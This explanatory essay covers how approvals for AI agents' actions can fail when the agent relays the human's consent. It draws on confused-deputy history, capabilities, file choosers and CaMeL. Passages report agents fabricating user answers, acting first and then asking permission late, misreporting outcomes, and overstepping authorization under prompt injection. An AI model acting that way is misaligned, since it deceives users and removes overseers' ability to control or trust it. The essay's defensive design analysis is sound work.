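# Approving an AI agent's actions when the agent itself relays the human's consent

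## How an approval travels between human, agent and gatekeeper

An AI agent is an AI model together with the tools, memory and software through which it acts for a user. Agents send email, delete files, run commands and pay bills. Because some of these actions can cause losses or are hard to undo, many agents must first get permission from an approver, usually the user but sometimes a second model. A gatekeeper, the component between the agent and the approver, decides whether a proposed action may run. It can be a few lines of ordinary code, a separate service or another model.

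In many products, the agent writes the approval question, carries the reply back, or controls what runs afterwards, so the approver's consent passes through the program it should limit. A related fault, long known in computer security, is the confused deputy, a program that ends up using its own authority for someone who lacks it. An old remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it.

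A small payment illustrates where an approval can go wrong. Marta owes her piano tuner 50 euros and tells her assistant, an agent with access to her bank account, to pay. A gatekeeper at the bank holds every payment until Marta approves it. The agent proposes the payment, Marta receives a request, she answers, her answer reaches the gatekeeper, and the payment goes through.

### The five steps

The proposal is the only step that has to belong to the agent. It is a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its arguments, here the payee, the amount and the account. A bad proposal does no harm if something stops it, but that safeguard can fail when the agent also decides whether a proposal needs approval. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, found that consequential actions taken without asking made up 4.2% of the reports and needless requests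 for permission 1.2%. People probably report damage more readily than an unnecessary question, so the ratio is a poor guide to how often each occurs. Still, it is fairly clear that stopping proposals should be left to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that shows prompts, checks permissions and runs tool calls. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a harness that pauses any tool call that needs consent and sends the user the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a rationale. With such a harness, Marta's assistant cannot skip asking her, provided that every route to her bank account goes through the pause.

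Marta now sees the action described on a screen, through either narration or trusted rendering. Narration is the agent's own description of the action, such as "Pay the piano tuner, 50 euros." In trusted rendering, software outside the agent's control reads the payee, amount and account number from the actual call and displays them. If the agent controls this step, Marta is approving its description, which may be accurate but may also omit an express fee, or name the tuner when the call contains somebody else's account number. She could not tell from the screen.

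An in-band approval is one requested or answered on a channel the agent can write to, such as the chat between Marta and the assistant. An agent that can write to the channel can supply the yes itself. An out-of-band approval uses a channel the agent cannot reach, such as a prompt that the bank sends straight to her phone. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "out-of-band" in much the same way for login codes, where a verifier generates a short-lived secret and sends it independently to the user's device. A second device does not guarantee independence from the agent, though. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that a passkey (a cryptographic login key) stored on the agent's own machine counts as a separate factor against a human thief but gives no independence from the agent.

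Authentication establishes who is speaking, for example that a yes came from Marta. Authorization establishes what that person permits, such as a payment of 50 euros to this tuner from this account. A bank can be certain of Marta's identity and still be wrong about what she agreed to. NIST's *Glossary* warns that many digital identity terms lack a single consistent definition, and product descriptions of "verified approval" often leave unclear whether the term means authentication or authorization.

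Next, the human's answer has to reach the gatekeeper, and an agent that relays it can lose it, misread it or make it up. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, describes one such case. A user started a planning session for a coding agent to interview them and record their decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken and sixteen times returned an acknowledgement with no answer. Each time, the agent claimed that the user had made a specific choice. It then saved the list and presented it as the user's decisions, and the user asked where the answers had come from. The damage was small, and the agent later reverted the document. But only the agent had handled the answers, so no other component could detect that they were missing.

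A digital signature removes most of this danger. Marta's phone uses a secret key to compute a value from the message she approves. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the value and that the message has not changed since. The assistant can then relay the signed answer but cannot alter it undetected. The worst it can do is fail to deliver the answer, in which case no money moves.

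The payment that finally runs should be the one Marta approved. Binding ties an approval to one exact action, so that a yes to 50 euros for the tuner cannot release 500 euros to someone else. This is usually done with a digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data changes. The gatekeeper computes the digest of payee, amount and account, the phone signs it, and the gatekeeper checks it again before releasing the money. Single use means that an approval expires once used, so it cannot be used to pay the tuner twice. Under a standing grant, Marta instead approves once, and the approval covers later payments of the same kind. If the agent controls this last step and the approval has no binding, the agent can run something different from what Marta saw, either by design or because it "corrected" a detail after she approved.

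These safeguards cannot replace one another. A signature over a digest proves that Marta's phone signed that digest, but no human can read a digest. If the assistant wrote the text above the button, Marta may have seen a description of a different payment from the one she signed for, even though her signature cannot be forged.

Kodathala and colleagues therefore look for failures in what the approver sees, what the approver's device signs, and what executes. If Marta confirms in the agent's own chat, the agent can tamper with both the question and her answer. A card on her phone protects her click, but the agent can still misdescribe the action if it supplies the card's text. In the researchers' defensive design, a gateway renders the card from the call, the phone signs the call's digest, and the gateway executes only the call it has stored. An approval passes their test only if a compromised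 agent could not produce it and it commits to exactly the action that runs. They break this test down into seven properties.

### Four reasons why relayed consent may be wrong

When an agent falsely reports that a human consented, the cause is probably more mundane in most cases than a lie or an attack. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and the same four can produce a false report of consent.

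An agent can go beyond what the human approved through an honest mistake. A user told an agent "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job whose name matched best and tried to delete it. The job could have been someone else's. Marta's assistant can make the same mistake if her address book lists two tuners with similar names. It correctly reports that she approved paying "the tuner", then pays the wrong one.

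An agent that understands the user's goal may also try to help by going further than the user would allow, for instance by using a login credential it happened to find. Suppose the tuner's invoice includes a late fee of 8 euros. The assistant knows that Marta wants the matter settled, so it treats her approval of 50 euros as approval of 58.

Text that the agent reads may also mislead it. If someone planted the text on purpose, this is called prompt injection. For example, while looking up the tuner's bank details, the assistant opens a document and mistakes some of its wording for Marta's wishes. The model lacks a reliable way to separate the user's instructions from everything else in its input.

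The last possibility is that the agent has aims of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, and the clearest examples come from simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a model secretly altered work it objected to and then reported a routine success.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating how often agents overstep from how often they are misled. Its 286 tasks, built from 44 documented cases, each list actions the user had not authorized but that were deliberately left technically possible. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2%. In matched comparisons, the rate was 23.5% under ordinary pressures that any assignment can contain and 17.6% when the environment held malicious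 text. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). These rates come from constructed scenarios and do not show how often real users meet either kind of pressure, but they are strong evidence that approval systems need to guard against more than attackers.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This is a correlation, and agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to see. Still, asking seems to go with better behaviour, which is a reason to want the consultation to work.

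### Why the agent's report cannot settle the matter

A mistaken, overeager, misled or dishonest agent can send the gatekeeper the same message: "Marta has approved a payment of 50 euros to the tuner." A gatekeeper that receives only this message cannot tell which kind of agent sent it. A more detailed or more confident message would not help, because the same agent writes the details.

A request for approval can mislead by its timing as well as its content. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) gave agents tasks with mock tools in which a single fact decided whether a critical action was allowed. Some agents read the fact, took the forbidden action anyway, and then asked for permission as though the action were still pending. If the approver refused, the agent could then report that it had been unable to proceed. The request looked routine to the approver, and only the environment's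 log showed that the action had already happened. Among 1,081 episodes in which an agent knowingly took a forbidden action, the final report was false in 70% of those with such a late request and in 8% of the rest. Part of that gap reflects differences between models, since one model both asked late and misreported very often. With model and task held constant, a false report was 2.8 times as likely after a late request.

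Better evidence than the agent's report exists, but it takes work to get. Lynch and colleagues judged whether a model had made a mistake or pursued a goal by examining what it appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how it behaved in slightly altered versions of the scenario. A gatekeeper with a payment waiting can do little of this. Anthropic therefore designed its own model-based approver to block a dangerous action whatever the cause, and removed the agent's messages from the approver's input so that it judges "what the agent did, not what the agent said".

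### How common runtime approval is

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, among them the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin. Fifteen had runtime approval, meaning that the agent pauses mid-task for a decision. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders or network access, and fourteen accepted written rules. The survey relied on public documentation, so it may have missed mechanisms that vendors do not describe. (A different survey of the same year, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), also covers 21 systems, but nearly all of those are research proposals.)

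Approval prompts vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that, by default, ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus asked little more than whether to allow the action. Claude Code showed the raw command and, for file edits, a preview of the changes. Products mostly gave fuller displays for file edits and whole plans, while routine requests to approve a single command typically showed one line of text. Many products also offered an "always allow" button, so a user who clicked it out of fatigue would be granting ongoing permission.

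One conclusion of the survey by Wang and colleagues, that no deployed system trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, has not held up. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, hands most such decisions to a model, and according to Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, in which users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions they had little insight into or control over. When a model replaces the human approver, the request and the answer still travel the same route.

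### Four questions for any approval system

Since the agent always makes the proposal, the other four steps are where designs differ, and each yields a question.

1. Who writes the request? Either the agent narrates the payment, or software it does not control renders the payee and amount from the call.
2. Who carries the answer? The agent may do so safely if it cannot forge or alter what it carries. A plain "yes" in a shared chat gives no such protection.
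3. What does the answer bind to? It might be this payment of 50 euros, any payment to the tuner, anything the assistant does this afternoon, or nothing in particular.
4. Who executes the action? A gatekeeper that runs the stored call leaves no room for a substitute. If the agent submits the call afresh after the approval, everything depends on whether the gatekeeper compares it with what Marta approved.

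## The compiler that overwrote a billing file

In the late 1970s, a user of Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers, wiped out a billing file by running a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Norm Hardy told the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and called it nearly true, with inessential details changed. The compiler had permission to write to the billing file for an unrelated reason, and it ended up using that permission for a user who didn't have it. An agent that holds its user's credentials and also reports its user's consent is in a similar position.

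### Why every permission check passed

The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a file name fixed in its code. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler its own right, the "home files license", to write to files in its home directory, SYSX.

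The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the billing file. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system did so because the home files license covered everything in SYSX. The debugging output then replaced the billing information.

The user had the right to run the compiler and to choose an output file, and the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, so every check passed. The system never checked whether the user had the right to write to the chosen file. The request contained only the file's name, with no record of who had supplied it.

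Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. Barring the compiler from writing outside the user's own directory would break a useful feature. The compiler could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. A special rule for (SYSX)BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until the staff added the license, and to foresee the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

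Hardy attributed the error to the compiler's position as a program that "serves two masters". Users gave it their authority by running it, and the license gave it more. It should have used the license to write statistics and the user's authority to write debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority each request relied on.

Tymshare then added a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to open (SYSX)BILL under the user's authority would now fail. Hardy thought the fix did not generalize well, because some applications needed more than two authorities and files were not the only resource with permissions.

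### Replaying the case with capabilities

The compiler's license is an example of ambient authority, permission that applies to whatever a program names because of who is running it. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone authorized to enter, so nobody has to choose a key. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, and the account it runs under determines whether the request succeeds.

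Systems of this kind usually store permissions in access control lists, which record who may do what to each resource. A capability system instead gives each program a set of unforgeable references, and the program can act only on resources it holds references to.

In Hardy's capability version, the compiler permanently holds one capability, which lets it write to the statistics file. For debugging output, it uses whatever capability the user supplies. A user can't make it overwrite the billing file, because the user has no capability for that file to supply. Typing the name "(SYSX)BILL" doesn't help, because the compiler needs a writable reference and the name is only a string. The attempt fails before the compiler opens anything.

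An access matrix, with a row for each party and a column for each resource, sets out the permissions in both versions.

| System | Party | User's own file | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access lists | User | write | none | none |
| Access lists | Compiler run by that user | write, from the user | write, from the license | write, from the license |
| Capabilities | User | write | none | none |
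| Capabilities | Compiler run by that user | write, handed over by the user | write, held permanently | none |

The narrower permissions in the last column are not enough to protect the statistics. An administrator could set the same permissions with access lists by letting the compiler write to (SYSX)STAT and nothing else in the directory. But a user could then name (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and destroy the statistics, as Hardy pointed out in an aside. The compiler's entry for that file is "write" in both versions, yet the overwriting works with lists and fails with capabilities. The two versions differ in how the compiler comes to use a permission, which the matrix cannot record. In a mailing-list discussion, *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (2019), Mark Miller remarked that most formal models of access control cannot even describe confused deputies.

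A Unix file descriptor, a number that stands for an open file, is close to a capability. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a version of Hardy's case in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler only the descriptor. The launcher cannot open the billing file if it has no right to it. The remedy can therefore be applied to a single program without replacing the operating system, though the launcher still relies on ambient authority.

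### Are lists and capabilities equivalent?

Miller and colleagues use the term "Equivalence Myth" for the claim, often made in textbooks, that access lists and capabilities are two ways of storing the same matrix, by column or by row. They object that a matrix is a snapshot, and that a complete description of a security mechanism must include the rules for changing permissions. They also point out that the references run in opposite directions. An access list is attached to a resource and refers to users, so programs need a separate way to refer to resources, such as file names. A capability belongs to a program and refers to a resource, so it can both identify the resource and grant access.

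They list seven properties on which systems differ, and two of them are relevant to confused deputies. "No designation without authority", their Property A, means nobody can refer to a resource without having the right to use it. They argue that no access-list system can have this property. "No ambient authority", Property D, means a program must select the authority it uses. Property A implies Property D, because if every reference carries its authority, choosing the reference also chooses the authority.

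Property D alone protects only partially. A compiler with separate keys for separate purposes can use each key only for its own purpose, but if it tries every key until one works, it is as vulnerable as before. Miller and colleagues write that with Property A, the common kind of confused deputy, in which someone designates a resource they should not reach, "simply cannot occur".

Their paper also answers the complaint that nobody can take a capability back. Alice can give Bob a reference to a forwarder, which passes his messages to the resource, and keep a switch that disables the forwarder. After she uses the switch, Bob still holds his reference, but it no longer works for him or for anyone he shared it with.

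In a mailing-list thread named after the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, Gutmann (2015) objected that anyone can demolish any number of myths by choosing examples carefully and proposing theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. Frantz (2015) quoted Jerry Leichter's complaint in the same thread that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering criticisms with extensions to the capability model. Leichter's point seems weak for revocation, since the forwarder design dates from 1974 and real systems used it. Gutmann's objection is harder to dismiss. Hardy reported that capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent list-based ones and performed excellently, but he gave no measurements and had worked on KeyKOS, a commercial capability system.

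Rajani, Garg and Rezk tested the claims formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They built a small programming language in which pieces of code run with different levels of authority and every memory location has an owner. Code may write to a location only if its authority is at least as high as the owner's. They gave the language two alternative sets of rules. The access-control rules check each write as it happens, while the capability rules prevent code from obtaining a write reference it may not use.

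Both sets of rules stop code from writing beyond its own authority, but the access-control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow, plus some others. For example, code that stores a reference to a forbidden location but never writes there runs to completion under access control and halts under the capability rules.

### Which confused deputies capabilities leave

Rajani and colleagues also gave what they believe is the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks for programs. Take a trusted program, an attacker who can run code alongside it, and the set of locations the attacker would like to change. The program is safe if, whatever code the attacker runs, at least one of two conditions holds for each of those locations:

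- **No control.** Any other attacker code would have left the same final value there.
- **Direct write.** The attacker could have written that value there without help from the trusted program.

If neither holds, the attacker has used the trusted program to influence something the attacker could not influence directly. A simplified version of Hardy's compiler fails this test under access control and passes it under the capability rules. These results fit the claims of Hardy and of Miller and colleagues.

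Three other small programs fail the test even with capabilities. In one, the trusted program copies a value that the attacker controls into a fixed, protected location. In another, it writes 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false setting that the attacker controls. In the last, the reference to the protected location is already in memory when the program starts, and the trusted program follows it and writes the attacker's value there. In all three, the trusted program already has a reference to the protected location, and the attacker influences what it writes without supplying a reference.

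Capabilities do prevent every attack if neither the trusted code nor the initial memory contains a reference to any protected location the attacker cares about. Rajani and colleagues concede that this restriction makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes. Hardy's repaired compiler would not meet the restriction, because it holds a capability to the statistics file and the user's source code affects what it writes there.

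Their alternative is provenance tracking, which labels each value by whose data influenced it and blocks low-trust values from being written to high-trust locations. They compared a simple version, which follows only direct copying, with a full version that also follows influence through the program's branches.

| What the attacker controls | Access control | Capabilities | Simple provenance | Full provenance |
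|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which location the program writes to | not stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| The value it copies to a fixed location | not stopped | not stopped | stopped | stopped |
| A setting that decides between two values | not stopped | not stopped | not stopped | stopped |
| The value, when the reference is already in memory | not stopped | not stopped | stopped | stopped |

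Full provenance tracking prevents all the attacks covered by the definition, but it also halts some harmless programs, and it costs more to run than the simple version. (CaMeL, a design for AI agents, applies related tracking to the data a model handles.)

Some influence is legitimate, though. A customer who compiles a longer program should get a larger bill, so the customer affects the billing file through the compiler. Rajani and colleagues let programmers mark such code as endorsed, which exempts it from the test. Human approval does something similar for an agent. Marta's assistant will inevitably influence her bank balance, and her approval marks one such influence as acceptable.

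The two papers agree that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent, but Rajani and colleagues are more cautious about why. They think Property A is the only one that access lists cannot have in principle, and they see no theoretical reason why a list-based system could not have the other six. Miller and colleagues partly allow for this, because they describe some of the differences as holding "in practice". The finding that access control is more permissive means only that more programs run to completion under the same policy, which is not in itself an advantage.

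The disagreement about confused deputies is mostly about scope. Rajani and colleagues read one of the 2003 paper's diagrams as suggesting that Property A makes all such attacks impossible, and they show that it doesn't. The 2003 paper claims impossibility only where someone designates a resource they should not reach, and it warns that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. A contributor to another online discussion, *Confused deputy*, similarly argued that a deputy is safe if it designates things only through capabilities, but that many normal deputies cannot meet that restriction and most of those are not vulnerable anyway.

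The remaining question is whether a program is a confused deputy when it writes to the right place but someone else has chosen the content. For approvals, the broader definition, which includes this case, is more useful, because Marta did not approve a payment that goes to the right piano tuner for the wrong amount.

### The agent that reports "the user agreed"

Suppose Marta's assistant has her full bank login. Like the compiler, it has two sources of authority. The login lets it make any payment from her account, while her consent covers 50 euros to the tuner. When the assistant submits a payment, the bank sees a valid login. If the assistant adds "Marta agreed", that claim, like the file name in Hardy's story, looks the same to the bank wherever it came from.

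*ACLs don't*, a paper on access lists, states the general problem: lists cannot support correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information gets lost as messages pass between them. Relayed consent involves at least the user, the agent and the gatekeeper. (OAuth proxies, which pass login permissions between online services, can become confused deputies too.)

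Some recent definitions of the confused deputy for AI agents don't cover this case. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the fault occurs when the agent has a right to a resource that the user lacks, as when an employee asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salaries. Marta has every right to pay from her own account, but she may not have decided to make this payment. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes her case better: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain of delegation. That would solve the salary problem, but it would not be enough here if Marta and her assistant can both use the whole account, because their shared permissions would include every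 possible payment.

Common software for building agents has this gap. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. ("Capability" here means only that a tool is available to the agent.) All three let developers restrict which tools an agent can call. By default, none checked the values in a call, such as the amount or the receiving account, against an authorization policy before running it. In effect, the model supplied "both the action and the authorization fact".

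Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a mock merchant account. LangChain's default code changed the payout account without authorization, while a gatekeeper with its own list of verified accounts blocked the identical call. The operator supplied that list, and no model output could alter it. This is an improvement, but the list records which accounts are acceptable in general. If the tuner's account is on it, the list still doesn't show whether Marta agreed to pay the tuner today.

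Tymshare's hat-switching call let the compiler state that it was acting on the user's authority. This was safe because the operating system looked up the user's rights for itself. This design suggests that an agent may likewise point the gatekeeper to the approval it is relying on, provided that the gatekeeper can find that approval in its own records or verify it independently.

A signed approval for one payment acts much like a capability, since it both identifies and authorizes the payment. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar design, in which signed certificates name a resource and the permitted access, and note that holders can pass copies to anyone. Copying a payment approval matters little if the gatekeeper accepts each approval only once.

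### Where the analogy breaks down

A user with less authority than Hardy's compiler gave it the name of the billing file. An agent can also overstep without anyone misleading it, as when the coding agent in Transluce's report received sixteen empty answers and filled in the user's choices itself. That agent was not strictly a confused deputy, because it did not misuse its authority on behalf of another party. The same remedy still applies, because a gatekeeper that requires independent evidence of consent will refuse approval the agent invented as well as approval someone else planted.

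The compiler also followed a fixed program, so its programmers could repair it. Miller and colleagues' argument about separate keys depends on the compiler using each key for its intended purpose, which ordinary code can guarantee but a language model cannot. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists three differences from the operating-system case: the agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its input, authority is spread over many parties, and the harmful request arrives inside a document or message rather than as an explicit call. In a test of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic summarizes, cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action requested in malicious text at an average rate of 60%, compared with 19% for flagship models.

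In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable". David C argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage, because the model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. The post favours safeguards outside the model and passes on a rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, an assistant that has read the tuner's invoice could still propose a payment from Marta's account for her to approve, but could no longer make one on its own authority.

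Surapani and colleagues are more optimistic about capabilities, writing that the confused deputy "cannot arise" if components can exercise only the authority in the references they hold. That claim is too strong in light of the 2016 results, since an agent may hold exactly the right capability and use it with the wrong content. They do add that a capability covering a whole email service still grants too much, and that no framework they reviewed enforced capability discipline from end to end.

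*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves a closely related limit for agents. In its system, a capability records who holds it, for what purpose, which kinds of data it covers, which operations it permits and where the data may go. An agent can pass on a narrower capability but never a broader one. A monitor outside the model checks every action against these terms, without looking at the content. If a capability allows posting to a place outsiders can read, the monitor cannot permit a harmless post without also permitting one that contains a secret, because the two differ only in content.

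The experiments match the proof. In one test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, secrets leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without the capability monitor and in 9 with it. All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could see. In a separate test, a monitor that searched outgoing messages for the secret itself stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks. Unlike a plain list of allowed destinations, capabilities also let a user withdraw consent. When the user cancelled a task and a worker agent tried to finish it anyway, the list let all five attempts through and the capability monitor refused them all.

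The harm an agent can do with a capability it legitimately holds therefore depends on how much the capability covers. A capability for a single 50-euro payment to the tuner leaves little room for misuse, whereas one for Marta's whole account leaves her relying on the assistant's judgement. Somebody also has to translate the user's wishes into a capability, and the later checks won't catch an error in that translation. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one external destination to the grant for convenience, the unchanged monitor let 30 of 45 attacks through because the grant now allowed them. A file chooser largely avoids this translation, since the user's own selection creates the grant.

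## File choosers that turn the user's selection into permission

Operating systems can run a program in a sandbox, where by default it cannot reach the user's files, camera or other resources. When the program needs a file, the system can show a file chooser and treat the user's choice as permission. If the system asked for permission separately, something would have to write the question and carry the answer back. The file chooser avoids this step, so there is no separate consent message for a program to lose, misread or invent.

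### How a powerbox works

Designers of capability desktops, experimental systems in which programs start with almost no rights, call this kind of file chooser a powerbox. Suppose Marta wants to read an invoice from the piano tuner in a sandboxed document viewer.

1. The viewer starts with no access to Marta's documents.
2. Marta clicks "Open", and the viewer asks the system for a file without naming one.
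3. A separate system process, which does have access to her files, draws the chooser.
4. Marta selects the invoice.
5. The system gives the viewer a capability to that one file.

*Announce* (2005), a mailing-list post, presented a powerbox for Gtk, a toolkit for building program windows. To Marta, the powerbox looks and works like any other file dialog, but unlike Hardy's compiler, it ties the right to use a file to her choice of that file. When she selects one, the program also receives the right to open it.

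macOS works this way. As Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* explains, the operating system displays the "open" and "save" panels in a separate process and extends the program's sandbox to whatever the user selects. Dragging a file onto the program's icon in the Dock has the same effect. (Apple itself used the name PowerBox in a 2011 talk for developers.)

Flatpak's *Document portal* describes a folder on Linux in which a sandboxed program sees only the files it may use. Snapcraft's *XDG Desktop Portals* adds that the program sees a different path from the one the user picked. A program that wants to add a file to the portal must hand over an open file descriptor, not just the file's name, to prove that it already has access. The portal has separate permissions for reading, writing, deleting and passing access on, and it can revoke each one.

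The user's selection determines which file the program gets, but not what the program does with it. If the viewer also has network access, it could send Marta's invoice to anyone. The program may also supply some of the wording she sees. Flatpak's *File Chooser* describes a request that includes a title for the dialog and can include a label for the accept button. A misleading title could give Marta a false reason for choosing a file, though the program would still get only the file she chose.

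A single selection can also grant broad, lasting access. On macOS, choosing a folder gives the program access to everything in it, including nested folders. A program can also save a "bookmark" that lets it return to a selected file after a restart.

### Protecting the button and the click

CapDesk and Polaris, two capability desktops, applied the idea only to files. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended it to cameras, location, the clipboard, text messages and other resources that belong to the user. In this design, each kind of resource has a privileged program called a monitor, and only that program can operate the resource. The monitor supplies buttons and other controls, called access control gadgets, that applications place in their own windows.

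A photo-sharing application might include the camera monitor's button for taking a picture. When the user clicks it, the monitor takes the photo at once and passes only that photo to the application. The application never gets control of the camera, so it cannot take a picture later, when the camera points at something else. For a video, the same kind of button starts and ends a session. Familiar keyboard shortcuts can also grant permission. For example, pressing Ctrl-V gives an application the clipboard's contents once.

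A click is good evidence of consent only if the user saw the real button and a person clicked it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, therefore prevents applications from changing the gadget's pixels. The gadget must be opaque and completely visible, and the kernel greys it out and disables it if anything covers part of it. The gadget responds only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, which gives the user time to notice it.

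To make sure that a click is genuine, the kernel sends input from the physical mouse, keyboard or touchscreen only to the application in use, and no application can generate input for another. The kernel also draws the cursor. When one application contains another, as a news page contains an advertisement, by default only the outer one can show working gadgets, because users might not realise they were granting access to the inner one. Counterfeit gadgets are less of a worry, because clicking a picture of the camera button drawn by an application grants nothing.

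Roesner and colleagues also tested what happens when the system protects only part of the display. An earlier design had let applications draw their own copy and paste buttons while the system controlled the cursor. In a study with 139 participants, the cursor showed each button's true function, but some buttons had the wrong label. Most participants (61%) reported not noticing the cursor's text, and only 44% of those who noticed it reported seeing a mismatch. False labels fooled participants in 87% of the trials that included one. Mentioning the cursor text in the instructions made no significant difference.

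This finding probably matters for agents' approval screens. Accurate details computed from the action may not help much if the agent's own description appears beside them and is easier to read.

Roesner and colleagues collected 631 publicly known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox to estimate how many the design would prevent. Better isolation between websites would address most of them. Among the rest, the largest group concerned access to the user's resources, and the design would rule out 36 of 44 such flaws in Chrome (82%) and 25 of 26 in Firefox (96%). These figures come from comparing each flaw with the design on paper, so they give little indication of the mistakes developers would make when building it.

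The researchers also examined how 100 popular Android applications used such resources in November 2011. Of the 143 uses they found, 62% directly followed something the user did and needed only one-time or session access. Another 8% ran on a schedule or depended on location, and for these the researchers proposed a gadget that lets the user set the time or place. They concluded that only five applications needed permanent access, for example to react to incoming text messages. This is strong evidence that a click is often enough for conventional applications. But those applications had fixed features, so their developers knew where to put the buttons, and an agent's developers usually can't know that.

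Even a genuine click on a real button doesn't prove that the user understood what it would allow. Roesner and colleagues concede that a dishonest developer may find it easier to get unintended permission through a gadget than through an intrusive prompt. They still prefer gadgets, because people learn to ignore prompts that appear too often.

### From a click to a request in words

These designs assume that a person makes the selection, and agents undermine that assumption. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that web browsers similarly rely on a person performing each action and seeing each page, which stops being true when an agent drives the browser. An assistant that could move Marta's mouse could choose files for itself, so a powerbox works for agents only if the system can tell their clicks from hers.

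People also use agents to avoid selecting every item themselves. The closest Marta comes to making a selection is typing a sentence. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) works out the agent's permitted steps from that sentence alone. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how it works before proposing an extension.

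CaMeL uses two models, following a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the emails, web pages or documents that the agent reads later. The quarantined model processes those but has no tools and can only return values such as a name or an amount. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

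Suppose Marta writes, "Pay the tuner the amount on the latest invoice." The plan might be to find the tuner's latest email, have the quarantined model extract the amount, look up the tuner's account in Marta's address book and send the money. Text in the invoice cannot add a second payment, because the plan was complete before either model read the invoice.

The invoice can still affect the amount, though. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter tracks which values depend on which. Before each tool call, a policy, written as a short Python function, examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call. (CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, but they are not capabilities in Hardy's sense.)

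One policy that Nikolaou and colleagues use as an example can be written as

*send money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted)*

and must hold at every point of every possible run. "Tainted" means that the value comes from an untrusted source. Marta's request would violate this policy, since the amount comes from the invoice. Refusing is safe but leaves the tuner unpaid. To get the payment through, Marta would have to state the amount herself, or the system would have to show her the amount it had read and ask.

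*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of information flow in agents, notes that CaMeL reports strong results on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, but argues that CaMeL gives no sound guarantee for agents that generate and run arbitrary code. AgentDojo suits advance planning fairly well because its tools have clear names and inputs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and four conditional branches.

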